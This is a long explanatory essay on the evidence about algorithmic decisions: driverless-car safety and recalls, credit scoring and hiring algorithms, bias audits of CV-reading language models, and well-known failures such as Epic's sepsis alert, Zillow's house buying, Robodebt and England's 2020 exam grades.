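Waymo supplies the mileage used to calculate every crash rate in this evidence, while its rivals supply no mileage figures. Cruise's 50 crashes would be a terrible record over five million miles and a good one over 50 million, and outsiders can't tell which figure is closer to its actual mileage. IIHS president David Harkey said the current data collection system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion.

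### Deaths, recalls and investigations

The best-known fatal accident involving a self-driving car happened in March 2018, when an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but the software kept changing its classification of her, and Uber hadn't designed it to expect pedestrians away from a crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, concluded that the immediate cause was the safety driver, who had been watching her phone.

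The worst accident involving Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, happened in San Francisco in October 2023, when a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi with no one inside. The taxi braked but still hit her. It then pulled over, which is normally the safe thing to do after a collision, but she was underneath, and it dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the following year. One accident can't establish a crash rate, but a human driver would probably have known not to move the car.

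Waymo's recent problems also involve unusual situations. School authorities in Austin recorded 19 times that its cars illegally passed a stopped school bus, once while a student was crossing the street. Waymo updated its software in November 2025 and issued a recall the next month. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after the software update. In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating 2,895 of the cars to find out why. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are also investigating a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January.

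Freeways have caused as much difficulty. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes a first recall, after cars drove past ramp-closure signs. The recall didn't solve the problem, and on 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that three of the cars had entered a closed construction area on Highway 101, and that another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that this was the second time in 2026 that the company had halted them in California.

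A week later Waymo filed two more recalls, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the fix (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*). The other concerns police officers directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which something briefly blocked the car's view of the officer.

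Waymo says nobody was hurt in the closed freeway lanes, so these incidents barely affect the crash rates. A low crash rate is therefore no evidence that the cars can handle a closed lane. People also pass school buses illegally, but no one has compared how often they and Waymo's cars do it per mile. Human and software errors do seem to differ, because driving through roadworks is usually one person's carelessness, while all of Waymo's cars run similar software and can repeat the same mistake until engineers correct it. The repeated recalls suggest that such mistakes can be hard to correct.

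### Gigerenzer's forecast

Gigerenzer's stable-world principle, that complex algorithms need stable conditions, seems to count against driverless cars. In *Staying Smart in a Smart World*, an interview with Behavioral Scientist, he says that algorithms do badly in situations that involve human behaviour, and city traffic is largely human behaviour.

Speaking about his 2022 book, Gigerenzer predicted that there would be no Level 5 cars, because human drivers are unpredictable and AI handles uncertainty badly. He expected Level 4 cars in restricted areas, and thought they would need a stable environment and more predictable people, which might eventually mean a ban on human driving. The notes to his later interview with El Podcast also mention changing infrastructure and redesigning cities.

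He has been right about the levels. There is still no Level 5 car, and Waymo still opens one city at a time. But no city rebuilt its streets for Waymo or banned human drivers. Its cars drove 271 million miles in ordinary traffic and had 96% fewer injury crashes than human drivers at junctions, 93% fewer with pedestrians and 86% fewer with cyclists. If unpredictable people were the main obstacle, the cars should have done worst in these situations, where other people's behaviour matters most.

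The failures fit Gigerenzer's view better. California stopped the cars on freeways, even though freeways are more orderly than city streets, with no pedestrians or cross traffic. The cars had trouble when workers closed a lane or an officer overrode the usual rules. A closure makes the existing map wrong, which is the sort of change he warns about.

Waymo's cars apparently detected school buses but wrongly decided that they could go. According to NHTSA, a defect could make the cars drive past a bus after first slowing or stopping for it. This is different from the recognition problem that Gigerenzer often points out, which is that a neural network needs thousands of pictures to learn what a school bus looks like, while a child needs one or two, and can still mistake yellow stripes for a bus.

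Gigerenzer's forecast is hard to test further, because "restricted areas" can grow to include most places where people live without proving him wrong. A better test is whether Waymo can return its cars to freeways by improving the software. If it has to rely on road crews and the police to send it advance notice of every closure, the environment will have adapted to the cars, as Gigerenzer said it would have to.

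## Do algorithms lend and hire better than people?

Lenders and employers lose money when a borrower stops paying or a new employee quits after a month, so they have a reason to test formulas against their own staff's decisions, and they keep the records to do it. In the best of these tests, the formulas produced better results for the firm than its staff did. It is harder to tell whether applicants also benefited.

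### How a credit file becomes a price

A credit file lists a person's debts, how long they have had them and which payments they missed. A credit score condenses the file into one number. Its designers typically run a regression on past borrowers to estimate the odds that someone with a given file will repay, then put the odds on a convenient scale:

score = A + B × ln(odds of repaying)

The constants A and B only set the scale. Lenders often choose them so that every 20 points doubles the odds.

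The lender then needs an interest rate that covers its expected losses. For a one-year loan, the break-even rate r solves

(1 − p)(1 + r) + pR = 1 + c

where p is the chance of default, R is the share of the loan the lender recovers after a default, and c is its own cost of borrowing. The invented figures below assume that the lender recovers 40% and borrows at 5%.

| Score | Odds of repaying | Chance of default | Break-even interest rate |
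|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | 16 to 1 | 6% | 9.1% |
| 620 | 8 to 1 | 11% | 13.1% |
| 600 | 4 to 1 | 20% | 21.3% |
| 580 | 2 to 1 | 33% | 37.5% |

If the law caps interest at 36%, the lender has to refuse the applicant with a score of 580. Even without a cap, it might refuse, because a higher rate makes the payments harder to meet and default more likely.

### A randomised test on car loans

American car buyers often borrow through the dealer, who sends the application to several lenders and picks the best bid. At one large lender, underwriters used to weigh facts such as income, past bankruptcies and the car's resale value, and decide whether to bid and at what rate. In 2013 the firm introduced software that could do the whole job, and then randomly assigned each application to the software or to an underwriter.

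Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, analysed about two million of these applications, which led to some 140,000 loans. The borrowers were risky, and 23.5% of the borrowers people approved defaulted. The default rate was 1.6 percentage points lower on the software's loans. Profit, as a share of the money invested, was 26.4% on the loans people approved and 2.7 points higher on the software's. The researchers had to estimate part of the profit because some loans were still running when the data ended, but the gain was almost the same (2.5 points) on the 19,000 or so loans that needed no estimate.

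According to the published version of *Rise of the Machines*, people and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. People did much worse than the software on risky and complicated loans, where lenders might have expected an experienced underwriter's judgement to be more useful than a formula.

Underwriters' pay explains some of the difference. They earned commission, so they had a reason to win the dealer's business even with a bid that was too low. For risky borrowers, the lender also restricted loans above 125% of the car's value, and human underwriters approved a cluster of loans right at that limit. After three years, the default rate on loans just under the limit was eight percentage points lower if the software had approved them. The software earned no commission, which is a different advantage from judging risk better, so the firm might have got part of the gain by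 changing how it paid its staff.

The selective labels problem affects lending too, since a refused applicant never repays or defaults. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but the experiment can't show whether applicants rejected by both the software and the human lenders would have repaid. The loans were also all made during years of economic growth, so the test doesn't show how the software would have performed in a recession.

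### Who gains from a better score?

The software's loans had interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher on average. Among loans with similar borrowers, cars and terms, the difference was still about 0.3 points. A 0.44-point increase would add about $4 a month to the payments on a $15,000 loan over six years at around 19%. So some of the lender's extra profit came from charging borrowers more.

Lenders who switch from a simple score to machine learning also change which borrowers pay more. Suppose a simple score gives 100 people the same 10% chance of default, and a more accurate model finds that 60 of them have a 5% chance and 40 have a 17.5% chance. The average risk is still 10%. Under the assumptions used above, the break-even rate was 12.2% for everyone. With the new model, it falls to 8.4% for the 60 and rises to 18.8% for the 40.

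In a 2022 paper, Andreas Fuster and colleagues used American mortgage records to study who would gain from machine learning. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain than others. Their market model predicted that slightly more people would get loans overall, but that interest rates would differ more both between and within racial groups. These effects came mostly from the new model's flexibility in fitting complicated patterns, and little from its inferring a borrower's race from other facts.

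Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found in a 2021 paper that credit scores predict default less precisely for minority and low-income applicants, mainly because their credit files contain less information. When a file contains little, a calibrated score has to stay close to the average, so a reliable borrower with a short credit history gets nearly the same score as an unreliable one. A better algorithm can't fix this if the relevant facts aren't in the file. Blattner and Nelson estimated that making scores equally precise for everyone would cut the gap in approval rates by about half.

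### Managers who overrule the test

Employers find it harder than lenders to define a good outcome. For jobs with high turnover, many settle for measuring how long new employees stay. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that filled low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. Half of the workers who had left did so within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training.

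The firms introduced an online test of skills, personality and judgement, which rated applicants green, yellow or red. Locations adopted it at different times, so the researchers could compare hires made with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer.

Managers could still hire whomever they liked. The researchers measured how often managers overruled the test by counting every pair in which a manager hired someone with a worse colour over someone with a better one, then dividing by the largest possible number of such pairs. Suppose five greens, three yellows and two reds apply for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and a yellow. The yellow is hired over three greens, which makes three pairs. Hiring both reds and a yellow would make 19, the maximum, so this manager's rate is 3/19, or 16%. The average across 445 managers' applicant pools was 22%.

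Hires' tenure was 6% to 7% shorter for each standard deviation by which a manager's rate of overruling the test exceeded the average. If managers overruled the test because they knew something it didn't measure, the ones who did so more often should have hired people who stayed longer.

The researchers could see hires but not offers, so a manager might seem to have overruled the test when every green applicant had turned down an offer. They got similar results when they looked only at cases with at least as many greens as jobs. They also partly addressed the problem of selective labels. A rejected candidate never does the job, but some candidates whom a manager passed over were hired by the same firm a month or more later. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14% longer than the red did. For greens passed over for a yellow, the difference was only 4% and could have been chance.

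This is close to the count of exceptions that Meehl asked for, and the managers' exceptions mostly failed. The test predicted how long people would stay, but greens, yellows and reds all produced about the same amount per hour. The hiring managers didn't usually supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Managers who choose their own teams for more complex work may make better exceptions.

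### An AI interviewer with a human judge

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested software in a different part of hiring, the job interview. They worked with a recruitment company that had received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Applicants who passed an initial check were interviewed by a human recruiter or a talking AI agent, or could choose between the two. The agent followed the same list of topics as the recruiters and told applicants that it was an AI. Human recruiters then reviewed every interview, along with the results of a standard test of language and reasoning, and decided whom to hire.

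*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, reports that the main comparison covers 53,660 applications from people assigned directly to a human or an AI interviewer. Recruiters offered jobs to 9.73% of the applicants interviewed by AI and 8.70% of those interviewed by people. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to stay a month.

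Among people who accepted an offer, the AI group was 6% more likely to still be employed after a month. This suggests that the extra offers were not simply due to more lenient recruiters, whose hires would probably have left sooner. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the new hires were no less productive. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that about 60% of the company's recruiters had expected the AI's interviews to be of lower quality.

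Jabarian and Henkel think the AI did well because it ran interviews more consistently while still responding to what each applicant said. With less variation between interviewers, recruiters could compare candidates more easily. This applies the argument about noise to gathering information instead of judging it. The experiment doesn't test whether software could make the final decision.

In 7% of the AI interviews the agent had technical trouble, and 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI. Recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. The evidence comes from one company and one kind of job. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study ended.

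When applicants could choose, 78% picked the AI. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a later analysis in which offering the choice helped the firm and highly skilled applicants but hurt less experienced ones. One possible reason is that people who chose the AI had lower test scores on average, so an employer may learn something about applicants from their choice.

### Learning from past hires

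Amazon's engineers began building software in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. They trained it on ten years of CVs sent to the company, most of them from men. Reuters reported in 2018 that the software had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. The engineers removed those penalties but couldn't be sure that the software wouldn't discriminate in other ways, and Amazon disbanded the team. Recruiters had looked at its ratings but never relied on them alone.

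The software was designed to pick people like those Amazon had favoured before. Even if past recruiters had been perfectly fair, this approach would have a second weakness, because a firm that interviews only the kinds of people who have done well never learns how others would perform.

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) presents an algorithm that gives credit for what the firm would learn. It adds an "exploration bonus" to each candidate's predicted chance of success, and the bonus is largest for the candidates the firm knows least about, as MIT Sloan explains. In an invented example, a firm has interviewed 200 people from one background and hired 30% of them, but has interviewed only eight from another and hired two, or 25%. The standard error, a measure of each rate's uncertainty, is about 3 points for the familiar group and 15 for the unfamiliar one. If the bonus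 equals one standard error, the unfamiliar group scores 40% against 33% and gets the next interview. If its hiring rate is still 25% after 100 interviews, its score falls to 29%, and the algorithm goes back to the familiar group.

Li and colleagues tested a hiring algorithm on past applications for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company. It chose stronger candidates than the company's recruiters had, and a more diverse group. A conventional machine-learning model also improved on the recruiters' hiring rate, but it selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. These results come from simulations, so they depend on estimates of how people the company never interviewed would have done. The algorithm also makes some worse choices at first so that it can make better ones later, which a manager with a vacancy to fill may not want.

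### Language models that read CVs

Employers increasingly use language models to read CVs. Auditors usually test them by submitting the same CV under different names. In 2025 Jiafu An and colleagues did this with about 361,000 invented CVs and five models. The models scored women slightly higher than equally qualified men, and Black men lower than comparable white men. The differences would change a candidate's chance of passing a cutoff by one to three percentage points.

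The results depend on how the employer sets up the model. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found in 2025 that instructing models not to discriminate removed the bias in simplified tests. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to be selective, bias returned, with interview rates differing by up to 12%, this time in favour of Black and female candidates. Auditing the model alone therefore reveals little about the system an employer uses.

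Applicants use language models too. Jiannan Xu and colleagues found in a 2025 study that models are biased towards CVs they generated. In simulations, candidates who used the employer's model to write their CVs were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own.

Human recruiters are biased too. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fake applications to large American employers, who replied 2.1 percentage points less often to those with distinctively Black names. So the models' biases are not obviously worse than people's. But audits of the models measure only whether a name changes the score. There is much less evidence on whether a model without that bias would pick good employees.

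Equal treatment overall can also hide unequal treatment within groups. The 2026 review of AI recruitment describes Galdón-Clavell's audit of a public employment service that used software to help match jobseekers to vacancies. Across about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022, the overall figures for different groups looked equal, but there were disparities by salary and age, and for some combinations of characteristics.

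### The Workday lawsuit

Thousands of employers manage job applications with software from Workday, an American company. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued it in February 2023. He says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its system and got none, and that some rejections arrived within hours. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the judge dismissed his claim that Workday meant to discriminate but allowed one of "disparate impact", meaning that a neutral-looking practice harms a protected group more than others.

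In June 2026 the judge in the Workday case let claims under California law go ahead, along with a claim that the software penalises signs of illness such as gaps in employment (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). Workday says its tools look only at qualifications and don't make hiring decisions. In September the plaintiffs asked to sue on behalf of everyone affected, potentially millions of people.

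Workday opposed this in November. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's argument that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000 or more people who have joined the age claim. Workday also says that applicants describe the same silence and rejections from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from the nearly 500 that hadn't. The judge will hear both sides on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates. Workday's applicants usually can't tell whether software scored them, whereas Amazon's engineers could find the problem by inspecting their own tool.

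### When the firm and the applicant want different things

Formulas suit lending and routine hiring better than most other decisions about people. The same kind of case comes up thousands of times, and the firm learns within months or a few years whether a borrower defaulted or an employee stayed. The firm also loses money on its mistakes, which gives it a reason to replace a bad model, though the property company Zillow still lost heavily by trusting its forecasts of house prices.

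But a bad loan shows up in a firm's accounts, while the profit lost by refusing a good applicant does not. So firms have a much stronger reason to reduce false negatives (bad risks they accept) than false positives (good ones they turn away).

Applicants can even benefit from the noise that firms want to remove. Suppose ten employers each shortlist 30% of a group of similar applicants. If their recruiters decide independently, and small differences of opinion settle who gets through, each applicant has a 97% chance of making at least one shortlist. If the employers all use the same formula with the same settings, the same 30% make every shortlist and the rest make none. Each employer may have chosen slightly better people, but most applicants have lost the chance that another employer would judge them differently.

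## Why have deployed decision systems failed?

An employer with a poor screening formula turns away some good applicants, but when a hospital or government department relies on a poor formula, people can lose medical care or income. The cases below are famous because they went badly, so they can't show how often such systems fail, but they are useful for finding out why.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

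American hospitals offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments, to patients with complicated health problems. Because this help is expensive, hospitals use commercial risk scores to choose who gets it. The industry estimates that such scores cover about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used scores, using the records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital.

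The hospital wanted to find people with complex health needs, but the score's developers had trained it to predict how much each patient would cost in the coming year. Cost is a convenient proxy for health needs because insurers record it and sick people usually cost more. The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995.

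At the same score, though, Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically marked patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. The health system spends an average of $1,801 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to several likely reasons, including difficulty getting to a doctor and lower trust in the health system. A formula that predicted cost perfectly would therefore still underrate how ill Black patients were, even though the developers had left race out of the inputs.

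To measure the effect, the team simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. This raised the Black share of patients marked for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, information not available to any model in advance.

The team's other experiment is a better guide to what a developer could do. They trained new models that differed only in the target they predicted, and looked at the 3% of patients each model rated highest. Black patients made up 14.1% of this group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic illnesses that flared up that year. The change made the model only a little worse at finding high-cost patients, since the second group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with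 16.5% for the first.

Doctors had a chance to correct the score, because they saw background information on patients above the 55th percentile and decided whether to suggest the programme. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among people with similar scores, and 29.2% if it had chosen by predicted illness. The doctors were working from the score's shortlist, so the study doesn't show whom they would have picked without it.

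Becker's Hospital Review reported that the manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer's team and the manufacturer then tried having the algorithm predict a combination of cost and health, which cut that excess by 84%.

### A sepsis alert that followed the doctors

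Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Early antibiotics save lives, so hospitals want early warning of sepsis. Epic, which makes the records software in many American hospitals, included a model to predict it in its system. The model was a regression on data such as vital signs, laboratory results and drug orders, and Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

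In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test on 38,455 stays in their own hospital. The AUC was 0.63. At a cutoff in the range that Epic recommended, the alert would have sorted the patients like this:

| | Developed sepsis | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

In a 2021 study at Michigan Medicine, the Epic Sepsis Model missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and seven out of eight of its alerts were false. Doctors had already noticed most of the 843 sepsis patients it flagged, and only 183 of them had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would therefore have had to check about 38 flagged patients for each one the alert could have helped. People who receive that many false alarms tend to stop reading them.

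Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from timing. When Wong's team also counted scores from the first three hours after sepsis began, the AUC rose to 0.80. By then doctors are ordering tests and drugs, and the model used some of those orders as inputs. Epic had also defined sepsis partly through hospitals' billing codes, which reflect what doctors diagnosed and when. So the model was partly predicting doctors' suspicions, another proxy target. In a later Michigan study, published in 2024, Fahad Kamran and colleagues found an AUC of 0.87 using scores from the whole hospital stay. Using only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, they found an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing.

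Epic revised the model in 2022. STAT, a health news site, reported that the new version used a more standard definition of sepsis, relied less on antibiotic orders, and came with advice to train it on each hospital's own patients. Local training helps with differences between hospitals, but it doesn't stop the model from learning from what the staff already suspect, so a hospital needs to test it on scores the model gave before treatment began.

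The old way of spotting sepsis was no better at avoiding false alarms. Nurses used a simple checklist of four signs, including temperature and heart rate, and counted a patient with two of them as a possible case. Matthew Churpek and colleagues found in 2015 that almost half of patients on ordinary wards met this standard during their stay.

An alert's usefulness also depends on how staff respond to it. In a randomised trial in a Cleveland emergency department, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues showed Epic's warning to doctors and to a pharmacist, who could follow up on the antibiotics. Patients got them after a median of 2.3 hours instead of 3.0. The trial had only 598 patients, but it suggests that a mediocre alert can be useful if someone is assigned to respond.

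Newer tools have had better results. In 2022 Roy Adams and colleagues reported on a system that had monitored about 590,000 patients at five hospitals. Among patients with sepsis whom it flagged before they had antibiotics, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The study wasn't randomised, and wards that respond quickly to alerts may be better in other ways. In a before-and-after study, a system at the University of California San Diego cut sepsis deaths by an estimated 1.9 percentage points. To guard against distribution shift, it labels a case "indeterminate" if the patient differs too much from those in its training data.

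### Zillow's houses

Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses in 2018. Its software estimated what a house would sell for a few months later, and the company made the owner a quick cash offer, did minor repairs and resold the house. In November 2021 Zillow shut the business down. It had written off $304 million on its houses in three months and planned to cut a quarter of its staff. The division lost $881 million that year. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said that house prices were far less predictable than the company had expected.

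Zillow lost money partly because conditions changed, as they had for Google Flu Trends. House prices rose quickly during the pandemic and then more slowly, so a model trained on the boom offered too much. Unlike flu forecasters, Zillow also had the problem that owners could choose to sell only when its offer was too high.

Suppose 300 houses are each worth $300,000 and the model's errors average zero. It offers $270,000 for 100 of them, $300,000 for another 100 and $330,000 for the rest. Owners who roughly know their house's value reject the low offers. Half of the owners with accurate offers accept, and all of those with high offers do. Now suppose the market cools and every house is worth $285,000, but the model's estimates don't change.

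| | Houses bought | Average price | Average overpayment | Total overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houses worth $300,000 | 150 | $320,000 | $20,000 | $3 million |
| Houses worth $285,000 | 200 | $315,000 | $30,000 | $6 million |

Even in the steady market, a firm using an unbiased model overpays by $20,000 a house. When the market falls 5%, offers that were accurate become too high, so the firm buys a third more houses and loses more on each. Zillow's real purchases followed this pattern. It bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter of 2021, up from 3,805 the previous quarter, and sold only 3,032. Press reports at the time described an internal push to buy faster and catch up with its competitor Opendoor, so some of the rise was a business decision.

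Lowering every offer doesn't solve the problem. If owners knew exactly what their houses were worth and accepted only offers above that, the company would lose money on every purchase, however low it set its offers. The business works only if enough owners will take less than the market value to avoid the trouble of selling on the open market. Opendoor stayed in business, but it lost about $1.4 billion in 2022, when interest rates rose.

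Human buyers also tend to win the houses they overvalue. But an individual investor buys a few houses a year, usually after walking through them, and different investors make different mistakes. Zillow's offers came from one system, and they were too high in many cities at once.

### Rules that people couldn't contest

The health-risk score, the sepsis alert and Zillow's offers all came from models trained on past data, but some of the most harmful systems followed rules that people had written.

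From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to identify welfare recipients it thought it had overpaid. Benefits there depend on income in each fortnight, but the scheme divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and treated the result as their income for every fortnight.

In an invented example, a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and then receives $600 a fortnight in benefits for the other half. Benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $200 a fortnight. She earned nothing while on benefits, so she was entitled to the full $600. But the scheme would average her annual income of $26,000 to $1,000 a fortnight, which would cut her benefit by $400. Over 13 fortnights, she would appear to owe $5,200. Averaging works only for people with steady incomes, which people who claim unemployment benefits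 for part of a year rarely have.

Australia's Robodebt scheme raised about A$1.76 billion in invalid debts against some 433,000 people. Recipients had to disprove the debts, sometimes with payslips several years old. A court case in November 2019 established that a debt based on averaged income alone was unlawful, and the government refunded the money. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal", and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. Before the scheme, staff investigated about 20,000 income mismatches a year and usually checked with employers. The automated system initially sent about 20,000 notices a week. The human process was slow and missed many real overpayments, but it could not have produced false debts on that scale.

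Michigan made almost the same arithmetical mistake. Between October 2013 and August 2015 its unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud. The software sometimes spread a worker's earnings over a whole quarter, including weeks when the person had no job. It then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked, and counted a missing reply as an admission. The penalty was four times the sum in dispute, and the state took it from wages and tax refunds. The agency later reviewed the cases and found that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings made entirely by computer were wrong. Even among another 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part, 44% were wrong. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

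The Dutch tax authority combined a learned model with a harsh repayment rule. From 2013 the model scored childcare benefit applications for risk, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones. Not having Dutch nationality could raise the score. Amnesty International found in 2021 that the officials weren't told why the model had picked an application. If they found a problem, the authority reclaimed the entire benefit, even for a missing signature or a small unpaid fee, so families could owe tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

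The model was only part of the Dutch failure. In 2014 a team of human investigators stopped the benefits of some 300 families at once because they suspected the agency that arranged the families' childminders. Replacing the model with such a team would not have helped the parents, because the all-or-nothing rule would have applied to the team's findings too.

England's 2020 exam grades are a better test of a formula against human judgement. The pandemic had closed schools and the government had cancelled exams. Teachers submitted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. Teachers tend to be generous, so the regulator, Ofqual, mostly used its own formula in place of their grades. In essence, the share of a school's students who would get a given grade was

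C + r(q − p)

where C is the share who got that grade at the school in recent years. The formula then adjusts for the ability of this year's students. From national data, q is the share expected to get the grade given this year's students' earlier exam results, p is the same figure for previous years' students, and r is the proportion of students whose earlier results were available. The teachers' ranking decided which students got which grades.

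A hypothetical class of 20 is at a school where nobody has recently got an A*, the top grade. National data suggest that 8% of this year's class should get one, compared with 5% of earlier classes, and all the earlier results are available. The formula gives 0 + (8 − 5) = 3%, or 0.6 of a student. Whether the best student can get an A* depends on how the system rounds that figure, not on her own work. Her case is like Meehl's broken-leg example, because her teacher knows something decisive that the formula leaves out.

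The formula lowered about 39% of teachers' A-level grades, but classes of five or fewer kept their teachers' grades. Private schools have more small classes, and their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points from the year before, compared with 2.0 points in comprehensive schools. After four days of protest, the government gave all students their teachers' grades. This raised the share of A and A* grades from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%, which was unfair to students in other years.

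Exams aren't perfectly reliable either. Ofqual estimated in 2018 that an A-level candidate in English language and literature had a 52% chance of getting the grade a senior examiner would have given, compared with 96% in maths. But an exam gives a student some control over the result. Ofqual's formula reproduced the national distribution of grades quite well, which was the goal ministers had set, but it was much worse at predicting the grade an individual student deserved.

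| System | Kind of procedure | Who looked at a case before the decision took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Health-risk score | Learned from insurance records | Doctors, for most of the patients it flagged |
| Epic's sepsis alert | Learned, but only a weighted sum | Nurses and doctors |
| Zillow's offers | Learned, including neural networks | Some staff, though the software set most of the price |
| Robodebt | Simple rule | Usually nobody |
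| Michigan's fraud system | Rules written by people | Nobody, in about 40,000 cases |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Learned score, followed by a simple legal rule | Officials who didn't know the reason for the score |
| England's exam grades | Fixed statistical formula | Nobody |

Robodebt's formula was very easy to understand, but that didn't protect the people it was used on. Journalists were explaining its error to the public by early 2017, nearly three years before the government stopped using it. Gigerenzer and Rudin could fairly reply that they recommend tested simple rules, and that nobody tested Robodebt's averaging against real payslips before using it on hundreds of thousands of people. But that reply implies that testing matters more than simplicity.

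### Lives that resist prediction

Even a careful designer may find that the outcome can't be predicted well. The best evidence comes from the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020. A long-running study had followed 4,242 American families, most with unmarried parents, from a child's birth around the year 2000. The organisers gave researchers 12,942 facts about each family from birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six things at age 15:

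- the child's school grades
- the child's "grit", or perseverance
- whether the family was struggling to pay for basic needs
- whether the family had been evicted
- whether a parent had been laid off
- whether a parent had taken part in job training

The organisers gave out the age-15 answers for half the families and kept back the rest for scoring. They used

R² = 1 − (the model's total squared error) / (the total squared error from predicting the average for everyone)

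which is 0 for a model no better than the average and 1 for a perfect one. Of the 160 teams, the best scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 makes the typical error 11% smaller than simply predicting the average, and 0.05 makes it less than 3% smaller. Many teams used elaborate machine learning. A regression with four variables, which were the mother's race, marital status and education plus a related measure of the outcome at age nine, did almost as well as the best of them.

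Splitting prediction error into bias and variance would lead one to expect this, since there were about 2,100 families to learn from and six times as many variables. But the teams' predictions were also closer to each other than to the truth, and all the teams did badly on the same families, which suggests the data lacked the information needed to predict accurately.

In 2024 Ian Lundberg, Salganik and colleagues published a follow-up that drew on interviews with 40 of the families. They separated two kinds of error. Some comes from having too few cases to learn the pattern, and more data would reduce it. No model with those inputs could remove the rest, because the survey left out something important, measured it badly, or took place before it happened, as when a parent falls ill when the child is twelve but the survey was done at age nine.

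A caseworker who visits a family may know things the survey didn't cover, but can't foresee that illness either. No caseworkers made predictions in the challenge, so it doesn't show whether they would have predicted better than the four-variable model.

A tool with a low R² can still be useful. Suppose 6% of families face eviction, and a tool correctly divides them into two equal groups, one with a 2% risk and the other with a 10% risk. Its R² is only 0.03, yet families in the second group are five times as likely to need help. It would still be wrong to treat eviction as likely for any one family in that group, since nine out of ten won't face it.

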